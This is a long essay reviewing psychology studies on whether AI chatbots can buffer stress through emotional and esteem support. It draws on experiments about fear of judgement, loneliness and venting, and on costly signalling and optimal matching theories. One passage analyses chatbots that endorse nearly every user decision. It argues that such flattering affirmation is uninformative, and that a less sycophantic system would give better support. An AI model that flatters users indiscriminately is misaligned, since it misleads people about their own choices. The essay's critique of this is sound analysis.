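People who are afraid to ask for help may not benefit from having it available. Inzlicht and colleagues noted that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to other people because they worry less about being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, examined whether this reduced worry also makes support from an AI system more comforting. Their six studies, with 3,341 employed American adults in total, all concerned minor social slights such as rudeness from a boss or a stranger.

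In a pilot survey, 199 people rated how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of judging someone negatively. Humans averaged 6.20 on a seven-point scale and AI systems 3.76. For empathy, humans averaged 6.41 and AI systems 2.69. Raveendhran and Foulk predicted that AI would benefit from both low ratings, because people would be less afraid of its judgement and it would easily exceed their expectations of its empathy.

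The table gives each difference in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. In Study 1, for example, fear of judgement averaged 3.45 with a person and 3.00 with an AI system on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation was about 1.02, so the effect size is 0.45 / 1.02 = 0.44. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | Participants | What took place | AI system compared with a person |
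|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Simulation, same recorded message under two labels | Fear of judgement 0.44 lower, negative mood 0.28 lower, anxiety 0.57 lower, stress 0.37 lower |
| 2 | 1,099 | Simulation, same recorded message under three labels | Fear of judgement 0.34 lower, negative mood 0.23 lower, anxiety 0.30 lower, stress 0.27 lower |
| 3 | 448 | Real exchange of one message each, with a person or GPT-3.5 | Fear of judgement 0.43 lower; no significant difference in mood, anxiety or stress |
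| 4 | 499 | Real conversation with GPT-4o under two labels | Empathy exceeded expectations by 0.28 more |
| 5 | 294 | Real conversation with GPT-4o under two labels | Empathy exceeded expectations by 0.35 more; perceived effectiveness 0.33 higher |
| 6 | 401 | Real conversation with a person or GPT-4o | No significant difference in perceived effectiveness |

In Study 1, participants imagined that they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived half an hour late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about it to a helper, and then heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a co-worker and half believed it came from an AI system. Since people may worry more about what a co-worker thinks of them, Study 2 added a stranger from a support hotline. Fear of judgement was about as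 high with the stranger (3.12) as with the co-worker (3.21), and lower with the AI system (2.80).

Study 3 was more realistic. Participants described a bad encounter from their own lives and got one reply, either from GPT-3.5 or from a person the researchers had recruited to be supportive. Those who wrote to GPT-3.5 again feared judgement less (1.39 against 1.74), but they felt no better afterwards than those who wrote to a person.

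Raveendhran and Foulk nevertheless conclude that reduced fear improved well-being in Study 3, on the basis of a mediation analysis. This divides the effect of having an AI helper into two parts:

total effect = effect through lower fear + effect through everything else

The researchers estimated that lower fear reduced negative mood by between 0.04 and 0.17 points on the five-point scale. Because the total effect was close to zero, something else about the AI's replies may have cancelled this small gain, or chance may have hidden a small overall benefit. The estimate is also uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned who got an AI helper but could not randomly assign who felt afraid. People who were still upset for other reasons may have worried more about the impression they had made, which would create the same link between fear and mood.

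The simulations may also exaggerate how much people fear a human helper, and therefore how much fear an AI system can remove. Average fear of a human helper was above 3 in both simulations but only 1.74 in the real exchange, on a scale where 1 means none. Lower fear also did not visibly change what people wrote. In all four studies with real conversations, participants used about as many words for anger, anxiety and sadness with an AI system as with a person.

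These results are some evidence that an AI system is easier to turn to. But Raveendhran and Foulk told everyone in their studies to ask for support, so they could not observe whether people turn to an AI system with problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Less fear of judgement would make the most difference to buffering in those cases.

### Relief after a conversation

Research on loneliness provides stronger evidence that AI support makes people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It did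 not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. It also fell in another group, who talked to the chatbot believing it was human.

The chatbot was therefore about as good as a person, but that person was a stranger from the same online platform. Each of these groups had fewer than 60 people. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question that seems to have been confusing, but the results held when they included them.

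A larger experiment, with 1,381 participants, helps explain why some chatbots reduce loneliness more than others. All participants talked to GPT-4, but the researchers gave it different instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when it acted as a general assistant that showed no emotion. It had no significant effect when it was limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants also rated how heard they felt, meaning how much the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with empathy and respect. The average rating was 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited tool.

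This is good evidence that an AI system can provide something like esteem support, because the researchers varied the chatbot's manner and kept the model the same. A mediation analysis suggested that feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did, though this analysis has the same weakness as the analysis of fear in Study 3. De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment with 713 people, asking about loneliness only afterwards, to check that asking beforehand had not influenced the answers. Loneliness averaged 25.6 after the companion and 36.9 after the limited tool, an effect size of 0.40.

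They also had people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Across the 314 people who finished, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size each day after that. A comparison group that only answered questions about loneliness averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Chatbot users don't seem to have started their sessions less lonely than people without a chatbot, which suggests the relief had mostly worn off by the next day. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

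The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls these effects "momentary reductions" and reports that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain them on their own. The Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that people who were lonelier at the start became less lonely after using the chatbot. The experiments measured loneliness, not stress, so they do not directly show stress buffering, though this pattern may resemble it. The pattern could also arise because people with low loneliness scores had little room to improve and very high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

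Another experiment dealt with anger and distress more directly. Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, had 150 students in Singapore vent about an upsetting experience in two sessions a week apart. In one session, they spent ten minutes writing to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, as if texting a friend. In the other, they wrote in a Word document, as they might in a journal. Half did the chatbot session first. The students reported less anger, frustration and fear after using the chatbot than after journaling.

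According to SMU's *When No One's Around to Listen*, an account from the researchers' own university, sadness and perceived stress, however, did not differ significantly between the chatbot and journaling sessions. Loneliness and perceived support were also no better after the chatbot. The perceived stress result counts somewhat against the buffering argument, since support is supposed to work partly by making events seem less stressful. But journaling may reduce stress too, so the chatbot could have helped without helping more than journaling did.

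### Whether people come to count on it

The evidence is mixed on whether such relief leads people to expect adequate help the next time something goes wrong.

Hu expected venting to the chatbot to raise perceived support, but it did not. In an interview for *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024), Hu suggested that this was because the students knew they were talking to something inanimate. A follow-up experiment with 279 people casts doubt on this explanation. In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that perceived support rose after venting while stress and loneliness fell, and that the changes were about as large when people knew the listener was an AI system as when they thought it was a person. But everyone in the follow-up vented to a responsive listener, so some of the improvement may have come from writing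 about the problem or from calming down after recalling it.

Raveendhran and Foulk came closest to measuring the belief that matters. In Studies 4 and 5, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but half thought they were talking to a trained hotline worker. They then rated the helper's empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". Participants who knew they had talked to an AI system gave higher ratings in both studies, 72 against 65 in Study 4 and 59 against 50 in Study 5. In Study 5, they also gave higher ratings when asked whether they could "really count on" this form of support to make them less anxious, less stressed and happier after bad encounters.

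Participants' ratings of whether the helper could assist them with other issues in the future differed even more (0.52 standard deviations). Raveendhran and Foulk included this question only to rule out another explanation for their results. The answers may be the paper's most interesting result for the buffering argument, because they suggest that a single conversation can lead people to expect further help. However, the question named either "this AI system" or "Alex", the supposed hotline worker. People could reasonably assume that they could find the AI system again but might never reach Alex. Their answers may therefore reflect how available they expected the helper to be more than how adequate they expected the help to be.

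Study 5 was also the only one of the six studies that was not preregistered, and its main result did not fully hold in conversations with real people. In Study 6, participants thought they could count on an AI system for support about as much as on a person. The case for buffering doesn't depend on the AI system doing better than a person. But the people giving support were strangers taking part in the study, so the result doesn't show that an AI system can match a confidant. And because none of the six studies included a group without support, they can't show how much talking with a person or an AI system raised participants' expectations of support.

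The finding that AI exceeded people's expectations creates a further difficulty. People who are pleasantly surprised by a chatbot's empathy did not expect it beforehand, so expecting it cannot have made the original event look manageable. If the experience raised their expectations, the next event could look manageable for that reason.

De Freitas and colleagues found some evidence that expectations can be about right. In their first experiment, in April 2023, people expected to feel considerably lonelier after talking to the chatbot than they actually felt. A year later, in the week-long experiment, one group only imagined using the chatbot and predicted that each session would reduce loneliness by an average of 4.4 points. The actual reduction was 5.9. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had made people more optimistic, though the two experiments measured expectations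 differently. Raveendhran and Foulk likewise think that people may come to expect more of AI with experience, which would shrink the advantage it gets from surprising them. Higher expectations would be better for buffering as long as the help met them.

### From relief to buffering

None of these experiments tested buffering itself, because none compared people under high stress with people under low stress. Raveendhran and Foulk asked everyone to imagine or recall a slight, and Hu and colleagues asked everyone to recall something upsetting. The experiments also measured feelings within minutes of the conversation, not symptoms that developed later, so they don't show what happens over weeks of use.

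The choice of stressor also favoured the AI systems. A rude remark from a supervisor threatens self-esteem and usually requires only reassurance, so esteem support suits it unusually well. An eviction or a bereavement would be a harder test of the claim that esteem and informational support help with most troubles. These experiments also provide little evidence about informational support, because the helpers were mainly trying to make people feel better. The unemotional assistant could give information, but information does not obviously relieve loneliness.

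The premise that one confidant is enough is also untested for AI, because none of these experiments followed people whose only confidant was a chatbot through a difficult period. Even human confidants did not protect everyone equally. Besides the studies in which only a husband or boyfriend was protective, two studies in the 1985 review found that confidants buffered stress for women but not for men. The experiments also didn't measure whether people felt indebted to their helper, so the claim that AI support creates no debt is based on common sense. That claim is probably right, but nobody has shown that the absence of debt makes the support more protective.

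*Social skills and the stress-protective role of social support* (1986) shows what a closer test might look like. The researchers asked a large group of new college students how much support they thought was available to them, and found evidence that this perceived support protected them from depressed mood under stress. They also checked whether the students' social competence, social anxiety or willingness to talk about themselves could explain the protection. They questioned some of the students again after 11 and 22 weeks to see how these traits affected the friendships they made and the support they came to expect.

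New students would suit a study of AI support for the same reason. Many have left their old confidants behind, and some will fail exams, run out of money or lose a parent while others have an easy year. Researchers could give a random half access to a supportive chatbot and ask them every few weeks how much help they expected from it. If the argument is right, the chatbot should prevent the most depression among students who arrived without a confidant and then ran into serious trouble. It should make little difference to the risk of depression among those who had an easy year, however much they enjoyed talking to it.

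## The case that support must cost the giver something

Some psychologists think the convenience of an AI system that comforts everybody at any hour removes part of what makes comfort valuable. On their view, people value support partly as evidence about who will help them later. Support is good evidence only if someone who didn't care about them would have been unlikely to give it. A kind reply that requires no sacrifice and goes to everyone would therefore not help its reader judge whom she can count on.

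This matters for stress buffering because perceived support is the belief that others "can and will" help, as Cohen and Wills put it. They thought this belief must come partly from receiving help or seeing others receive it, but they had little direct evidence about which kinds of help produce the belief.

### The banker's paradox

Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, gave an evolutionary version of the argument that starts from a common complaint about banks. A bank has limited money to lend, so it prefers customers who are likely to repay. The people who need a loan most are usually the worst risks, and so the least likely to get one.

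Tooby and Cosmides argued that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced the same problem in deciding whom to help. Someone with a badly broken leg needed food and protection more than ever, but she was also less likely to return the help, because she might die or never fully recover. Anyone who nursed her also had less time for other people. Some emergencies don't create this problem. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes a moment and leaves him as useful as before, so even a selfish companion might do it. Nursing him through months of dangerous illness takes far more time and effort, and it may fail.

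One protection was to be hard to replace. Suppose several members of a band bring in a lot of meat, but only one can set bones. If a hunter and the bone-setter both fall ill, their companions have more reason to save the bone-setter, even if the hunter's meat was worth more to them. Tooby and Cosmides predicted that people would therefore want others to value them for their individual qualities, and would resent a newcomer with the same talents. They knew of no experiments on these traits and relied on everyday observations, such as how often people praise someone by calling her irreplaceable.

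Friends who care deeply about one's welfare are valuable but hard to identify. In good times, a fair-weather friend behaves much like a devoted one, and waiting for a disaster to find out the difference is dangerous. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected people in real trouble to watch closely what others do, and to change their opinions of others most at those times. The best evidence of commitment, in their view, is how much a person will give up for each unit of benefit to a friend. Safe modern lives provide few such tests, which they thought might explain why someone with many warm acquaintances can still feel lonely.

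This argument is about what would have been useful in the distant past, so it can't establish how people form beliefs now. But it implies that another warm contact whose warmth has never been tested should do little for that kind of loneliness. The short-lived relief that De Freitas and colleagues found with a companion chatbot is only weak evidence for this prediction, because relief after a pleasant talk with a human stranger might fade just as fast.

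### Empathy as a prediction

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies similar reasoning to AI. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) argues that people value empathy as a sign of what future interactions will be like, as well as for comfort. A related short paper, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), proposes that empathy from a person changes what the receiver expects about closeness and commitment, and that it does this less well when it is easy to give, automated or outsourced.

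Suppose a man's father dies and a friend sends him two thoughtful paragraphs. If he later learns that a chatbot wrote them, he may still find them true and kind. But he can no longer infer that his friend spent part of an evening thinking about him, and he has less reason to expect her to come to the funeral.

In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to later when they need help.

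A message can be comforting without predicting further support from its sender. Festor (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that how empathic a message seems depends mainly on its wording, regardless of who people think wrote it. Yet in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people preferred to receive empathy from humans even though they rated the AI's words higher. They may have rated how comforting the words were but chosen the source for other reasons, perhaps including what it might offer later. Perry's own evidence comes from experiments on effort and on AI involvement in writing messages, which bear on the effect of labels.

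### When an act is evidence of commitment

Perry calls effortful empathy a "costly signal", a term from economics and biology. Such an act is evidence of commitment because an uncommitted person would not find it worth the effort.

Suppose Nora has recently moved to a new town and made friends with a colleague, Tom. Her car breaks down at two in the morning, 60 miles away, and she calls him. If he drives out to fetch her, he will lose a night's sleep, which we can value at 4 units, but he will keep and strengthen the friendship. If he is committed to the friendship and expects it to last for years, that is worth 10 units to him. If he only wants somebody to have lunch with, and could easily find somebody else, it is worth 2.

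A committed Tom makes the drive, because 10 − 4 = 6 is a gain. An uncommitted Tom stays in bed, because 2 − 4 = −2 is a loss. The drive therefore separates the two whenever

gain to an uncommitted giver < cost of the act < gain to a committed giver

which here is 2 < 4 < 10. A kind text message costs perhaps 0.1 units, so both versions of Tom would send it. An act can also cost too much to be informative. If Nora needed a favour that cost 50 units, both versions would refuse, and she could not tell from the refusal which one she was dealing with.

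Ohtsubo and Yamaguchi (2017), in *People Are More Generous to a Partner Who Pays Attention to Them*, explain that a woman who gets an expensive present during courtship can infer that the man is serious about her, because he can't afford to give one to every woman he meets. A man who wanted only short affairs would have to buy another present for each woman.

Real people are less predictable than this. A committed friend may have a sick child at home, and an uncommitted one may happen to be awake and bored. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, allows for such exceptions. If *p* is Nora's initial belief that Tom is committed, *a* is the probability that he would act this way if committed, and *b* is the probability that he would do so if not, then

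belief afterwards = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose Nora starts with a 0.5 probability that her friend is committed to her. A committed friend would make the drive with probability 0.6 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.05, so the drive raises her estimate to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.300 / 0.325, or about 0.92. A committed friend would send a kind text with probability 0.95 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.8, so a text raises her estimate only to 0.475 / 0.875, or about 0.54. Affirmation that everyone gets has a probability of 1 in both cases, so it leaves her estimate at 0.5.

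To get from commitment to perceived support, suppose a committed friend would give Nora serious help in a crisis with probability 0.9, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1. After the drive, the chance that Tom would help is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1, or about 0.84. The table gives all the results, including what Nora should conclude if Tom doesn't act. All the numbers are invented.

| What Tom does | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Nora's belief that he is committed | Chance of help in a crisis |
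|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the night-time drive | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Refuses to make the drive | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Sends a kind text | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Sends no text | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gives the affirmation he gives everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The drive gives Nora good reason to think Tom would stand by her in a crisis. If she later hears that her job is at risk, the news should frighten her less. The text gives her little reason to expect such support, and universal affirmation gives her none.

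She learns more from silence, though, than from a text. Nearly all committed friends would have sent a text, so its absence lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.20, while its arrival raises it by only 0.04. Small kindnesses can also add up. If each text were independent evidence, about fifteen would raise her belief as much as the drive. They probably aren't independent, since some people just text a lot, but regular small kindnesses could still matter. But when everyone receives affirmation, two hundred messages leave her belief at 0.5, and because the sender never withholds them, she can't learn from silence either.

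### An experiment on paying attention

Ohtsubo and Yamaguchi tested how people respond to a partner's attention, a signal that takes very little effort to send. Students in Japan sat alone at computers and answered 20 difficult trivia questions. The researchers told each student that a partner elsewhere could check which question the student was working on, and that a red light on the screen would turn blue whenever the partner checked. The partner was not allowed to help, so the attention had no practical use. The partner did not actually exist, and a program controlled the light.

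In one group, the partner supposedly chose when to look, and the light was blue for about 80% of the questions. In another, the partner could look but never did. In the third, the light was also blue about 80% of the time, but the students had learned that the computer decided when the partner looked.

Afterwards, students rated their intimacy with the partner from 1 to 7. Intimacy meant how much the partner had cared about them, and how well the partner would understand and accept them if the two became friends. The researchers recruited 129 students and analysed 103, excluding 14 because of procedural errors or misunderstandings and 12 who openly doubted that the partner existed. Intimacy averaged 4.50 when the partner chose to attend to them, 3.68 when the computer required it, and 2.83 when the partner did not attend to them.

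Both gaps are about one standard deviation, which is large. Students saw the blue light equally often either way, so the first gap shows that they cared whether the attention was voluntary. The second shows that a partner seemed colder when they chose not to look than when they had no choice, much as a missing text would count against Tom.

The evidence that attention makes people more generous is much weaker. Students divided 500 yen, then about five dollars, between themselves and the partner in three games with slightly different rules. In the standard version, they gave an average of 213 yen after chosen attention, 199 after imposed attention and 163 after none. Across the three games, the difference between chosen attention and none was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the difference between chosen and imposed attention was not. When Ohtsubo and Yamaguchi put the 12 doubters back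 in, the overall effect was no longer significant (p = 0.112). They calculated that a reliable test of chosen against imposed attention would need 450 students in each group.

The games measured what students would give, not what they expected to receive. In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *It's the Attention That Counts*, Ohtsubo, Matsumura and colleagues (2014) asked directly about expected help. Over 300 students imagined receiving support from a friend in three situations. In one, the friend listened to a problem that had been worrying the student. Some students read that the friend had already noticed they looked unhappy, and others that the friend had no idea. The researchers also varied whether the friend's advice solved the problem and whether the friend listened for 30 minutes or five hours.

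Students felt closer to a friend who had noticed, and they thought that friend more likely to help them in times of need. Whether the support had actually helped did not significantly affect how much future help they expected. A smaller replication with 105 students found the same. These results concern imagined friends, but they are unusually relevant to the question because they link a feature of one supportive act to a belief about later help.

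These findings also count against the simplest form of the cost argument. Students expected no more help from a friend who listened for five hours than from one who listened for half an hour, even though the first gave ten times as much time. Overall they felt no closer to the friend who listened longer either, although the extra time mattered in one of the three situations. Ohtsubo and colleagues suggested that people may need to experience the time themselves for it to have an effect.

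Ohtsubo and colleagues argue that attention can signal commitment even when it takes little effort, because people have a limited amount of it. A friend who keeps track of Nora's moods has less attention left for others, so she can take his attention as a sign that she matters more to him than they do. Technology has not removed this limit. Ohtsubo and colleagues cite research showing that people with large networks of phone contacts spend less time on each call. However, they did not test whether attentive friends are in fact more committed, so attention could be a poor guide to commitment.

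An AI system's attention has no comparable limit from the user's point of view, since it can talk to Nora all night without neglecting anyone else. Running it costs the company money, but the company spends that money on whoever opens the app, so the expense isn't evidence that Nora matters.

Ohtsubo and colleagues also suggest that support that costs the giver little can work when it is spontaneous and well timed, because it shows that the giver was already paying attention. Support that someone has asked for would have to be costly, since the person asking wants to know how much the giver will do. If they are right, most support from chatbots falls short because it is neither spontaneous nor costly. An app that asked every user how they were each morning would not fix this, since it would send the question whether or not anyone had noticed that a user was unhappy.

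### Honest signals can be free

Biologists have long debated whether signals must be costly to be honest. The standard example is the peacock's tail, which is supposed to show that a male is healthy because a weak one could not spare the resources to grow it. But in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) proved that animals with conflicting interests can send honest signals that are not costly, because sending false ones would be.

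Their simplest model makes this clear. An animal of quality *q* can send any signal *s*, and others take *s* as a claim about its quality. The cost is

cost = 0 if s ≤ q, and infinite if s > q

so an animal can claim any quality up to its own for nothing, but dies if it exaggerates. Every animal benefits from seeming as good as possible, so each one signals exactly its true quality and pays nothing. Lachmann and colleagues showed that gentler cost functions can have nearly the same result, provided that the cost rises steeply enough once an animal starts to exaggerate.

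A male sparrow's black bib signals fighting ability but takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can easily check the signal by coming closer or starting a fight, so they attack weak birds with impressive bibs. A peahen can't check a male's genes until her chicks have grown, so she needs a signal that is hard to produce.

Later models support the general point. According to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, honest signals can be free or even benefit the sender. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, repeated interaction is enough to make cheap signals reliable. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, signals are reliable if those who have been deceived punish the liar harshly.

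The condition for Tom's drive therefore needs a correction. It used a single cost for both versions of Tom, but the cost can differ between them:

- For an uncommitted giver, the cost must exceed the gain.
- For a committed giver, the cost must be below the gain, and it can be zero.

If Tom cares about Nora, he may like driving at night and be pleased that she rang. The drive is then no burden to him overall, but it is just as good as evidence that he cares, because a man who didn't care about her would have found it a nuisance. The argument requires that the same act would have been a burden to someone uncommitted. The claim that support must cost the giver something is false if it means that the giver has to suffer.

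This correction also removes much of the conflict with Cohen and Wills, who thought that people usually give effective support in daily life without feeling that they are giving anything. Tooby and Cosmides likewise expected people to enjoy helping their friends, and they objected to defining altruism by its cost. They pointed out that someone who knows the way back to camp can save a lost companion just by letting him follow.

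Help that goes unnoticed can't serve as evidence, though people may still learn from the general pattern. Nora might know that Tom is dependable without being able to name anything he has done.

People also use cheap signals all the time. Tom can tell Nora "Ring me whenever you like" without any effort, and she can check by ringing. If he never answers, she will think less of him and may tell their colleagues. Lachmann and colleagues predicted that cheap signals would be enough when people's interests coincide or they can check a claim. They expected people to want costly signals in one-off meetings, for claims that nobody can check, and when a liar would gain more than he would probably lose by being punished. Nora can't easily test whether Tom would look after her through a long illness, so she has more use for costly signals of that than of his willingness to answer the phone.

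If a chatbot tells a user that it is always there and that it cares about her, she can check only the first claim, by opening the app at three in the morning and seeing whether it replies. If the second claim is false, her friends can't shame the chatbot for it. She can penalise the company for replies she dislikes by cancelling her subscription, but that is a poor safeguard against insincere praise, because people may well like it.

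### Cost, selectivity and the freedom to withhold

The argument so far has not distinguished between three features of support that usually occur together in friendships. Cost is what the giver gives up. Selectivity is giving to some people more readily than to others. The freedom to withhold is the giver's ability not to give.

A nurse on a night shift gives up her sleep to look after a patient. She would do the same for any other patient and can't refuse without risking her job, so her effort is hardly evidence that she would visit him at home next month, though it may comfort him a great deal. A friend who remarks that he has been quiet lately gives up almost nothing. But she doesn't follow everybody's moods, so her remark is some evidence that she would help him later.

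By Bayes' rule, support raises a recipient's belief that the giver is committed only if a committed giver is more likely to offer it than an uncommitted one. If givers can't withhold support, or can but give it to everyone anyway, both probabilities are 1 and the belief doesn't change. Support is therefore evidence of commitment only when givers can withhold it and favour the people they are committed to. On this analysis, cost matters mainly because it makes givers selective, and it is one of several things that can do so.

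The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Students responded strongly to whether attention was voluntary and hardly at all to whether a friend had listened for five hours. Ohtsubo and Yamaguchi also describe earlier studies in which costly acts, such as giving an expensive birthday present, conveyed commitment better than less costly ones, such as wishing someone a happy birthday. Cost could explain that difference, but so could selectivity, because people give expensive presents to fewer people.

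No experiment described here varied selectivity alone, since each student in the trivia studies believed that the partner had only one person to watch. A better test would give the partner three students to watch. In one version, the partner would look at each student 16 times. In the other, the partner would be free to choose and would look at one student 16 times and at the other two twice each. The favoured student would receive the same amount of attention in both versions. If selectivity matters most, she should expect more help from the partner who favoured her, even though that partner went to less trouble, looking only 20 times in total instead of 48.

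A supporter can also be selective about what people do instead of who they are. Praise from a strict teacher who praises one essay in twenty is valuable, even though she gives up nothing by offering it. Her students learn that an essay is good, although they don't learn whether she would help them in a crisis. An AI system could be just as selective about what it endorses. Suppose the man who stayed at work and missed his sister's birthday dinner thinks his decision was equally likely to be right or wrong. If a chatbot endorses 95% of good decisions and 90% of bad ones, its approval should raise his confidence that he was right only from 0.50 to 0.51. If it endorses 95% of good decisions and 20% of bad ones, the same words should raise it to 0.83.

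Making an AI system less sycophantic could therefore improve its informational support without requiring any sacrifice from the giver. The system's approval would still be no better evidence of commitment, because it would evaluate a stranger's decision in the same way.

### Whether a reliable tool needs to be committed

People rely on many things that have no commitment to them. A woman with six months' pay in the bank, for example, is less afraid of losing her job. Believing that a chatbot will help her might calm her in the same way.

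The banker's paradox supports this reply. Human helpers desert people in trouble because their time and money are limited and a person in trouble is a bad investment. A banker with unlimited money would have no reason to turn anyone away. Borrowers could learn nothing from his loans about how he regarded them, but they would still have the money. An AI system's comfort is similar. Because it isn't limited in the way human help is, it is worthless as evidence of commitment, but users also lack the usual reason for needing such evidence. They mainly have to judge the "can" in "can and will", which is whether the system can provide adequate help.

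This answers the cost argument for informational support and for someone to talk to at night, but not for help that the system can't provide. Nora still needs somebody to fetch her from the roadside, so she needs evidence about who would come. A devoted friend will also try to help with troubles that neither of them foresaw, whereas a tool helps only with what it can do. And a tool's availability depends on the company that runs it. If a woman who pays for a chatbot subscription loses her job, she may have to cancel it just when she needs it most, so the price recreates the banker's paradox.

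Esteem support is a harder case because it consists of evidence about the giver's attitude, which savings can't replace. Affirmation that everyone receives gives no such evidence to someone who reasons as Nora does. Many users may not reason that way and might feel valued anyway. A chatbot can also tell the man with the angry sister that most people would feel hurt in his place, which may be true and reassuring whatever the chatbot's attitude to him.

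*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry's critique of AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the receiver thinks of the giver. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child regards it as genuine, and therapy could benefit people whose distrust of psychologists keeps them away from it. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI empathy is worthless, since comfort may calm people who draw no conclusions from it. It is less effective against the claim about prediction, because the parent really is committed and the child will come to rely on that commitment over the years.

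An AI system could also make it harder to learn which people are committed. Ohtsubo and colleagues mention an argument that modern technology, medicine and law have removed many of the situations in which people once needed a friend's costly help and could see who would give it. A chatbot that deals with Nora's smaller troubles might remove more of those situations. If she never rings Tom about a bad day or a frightening letter from her landlord, he has no occasion to help or make excuses, and she will have little idea whether he would help on the night her car breaks down.

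## The case that support must fit the problem

Some psychologists would judge all support by whether it meets the need that a stressor creates. When Nora's car breaks down at night, she needs a lift. A stranger who is driving her way can give her one without going out of his way, while a friend who stays up until dawn sending her kind messages leaves her at the roadside. On this view, an AI system could buffer stress if its replies fitted its users' troubles, and even a devoted friend could fail to if the support didn't fit. Free affirmation would help with some troubles and be useless or harmful with others.

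### Optimal matching

In 1985, Cohen and Wills proposed that support should match the stressor, and in 1990 Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell developed the idea into a theory called optimal matching. The theory aimed to specify which type of support best prevents harm to health after each kind of stressful event (Cutrona, 1990, *Stress and Social Support*).

*Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults* describes the theory's two broad kinds of support. Action-facilitating support, such as advice, goods and services, helps people remove the stressor. Nurturant support, such as empathy, expressions of esteem and a sense of belonging, helps them cope with the stress. Unlike Cohen and Wills, Cutrona and Russell count emotional and esteem support separately.

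The kind of support people need depends largely on how far they can change the event or its consequences (its controllability). A student with an exam in three weeks can still study, so she needs good notes and a timetable more than sympathy. A woman whose mother has died can't change that, so she needs sympathy and company. "There was nothing you could have done" may comfort the bereaved woman, but it would be bad advice for the student. The National Cancer Institute overview gives the strict form of the theory, which holds that support improves people's appraisals and coping only to the extent that it matches the demands of the stressor.

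Tests of the theory have given mixed results. In one, 60 married people told their spouse about a stressful event, and observers rated how controllable it was. Spouses gave information most often when the stressed person had a lot of control, as the theory recommends. But of the five types of support the researchers coded, information was the only one that people valued differently depending on how controllable the event was. It also mattered whether the listening spouse could control the event, perhaps because a man who complains to his wife about the housework may want her to do some of it.

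Cutrona, Shaffer and colleagues (2007), in *Optimally Matching Support and Perceived Spousal Sensitivity*, filmed 59 married couples confiding in each other and compared the support people got with what they seemed to be asking for. When people expressed emotion, those who got emotional support tended to see their partner as sensitive, while those who got some other kind of support tended to see their partner as less sensitive and were less satisfied with the marriage. When people asked for information, getting it did not make their partner seem more sensitive, though criticism or sarcasm made the partner seem less so.

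The amount of support can also differ from what a person wants. *Disappointment's sting is greater than help's balm* reports two studies, of 44 and 38 couples, in which people recorded every day for three weeks how much emotional and practical support they had wanted and received. On days when people got less of either kind than they wanted, they had worse moods and felt worse about the relationship. Getting the emotional support they wanted was linked to feeling better about the relationship but not to better moods. Getting more than they wanted made little difference.

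These findings support a weaker claim than the theory makes. Too little support seems to do harm, while unneeded support is mostly harmless, which favors a chatbot that comforts everyone. But none of these studies tested whether matched support weakens the link between stress and later symptoms. The diary studies also compared support with what people wanted, which may differ from what their problem requires. If the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner wants to hear that he was right, a chatbot that tells him so gives him the support he wants, even if his problem requires something else.

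### Comfort and recovery

People usually want comfort when they are upset, and most believe that talking about a bad experience makes it less distressing. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, reviewed earlier research that contradicts this belief. For example, experiences that people told others about still upset them as much as experiences they kept secret. Yet people who talked about an emotional event consistently thought that talking had helped them.

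Nils and Rimé explained this by distinguishing relief from recovery. A sympathetic listener brings relief, which fades within hours. Recovery means the event no longer upsets the person. It requires thinking differently about the event, because the same interpretation keeps producing the same emotion.

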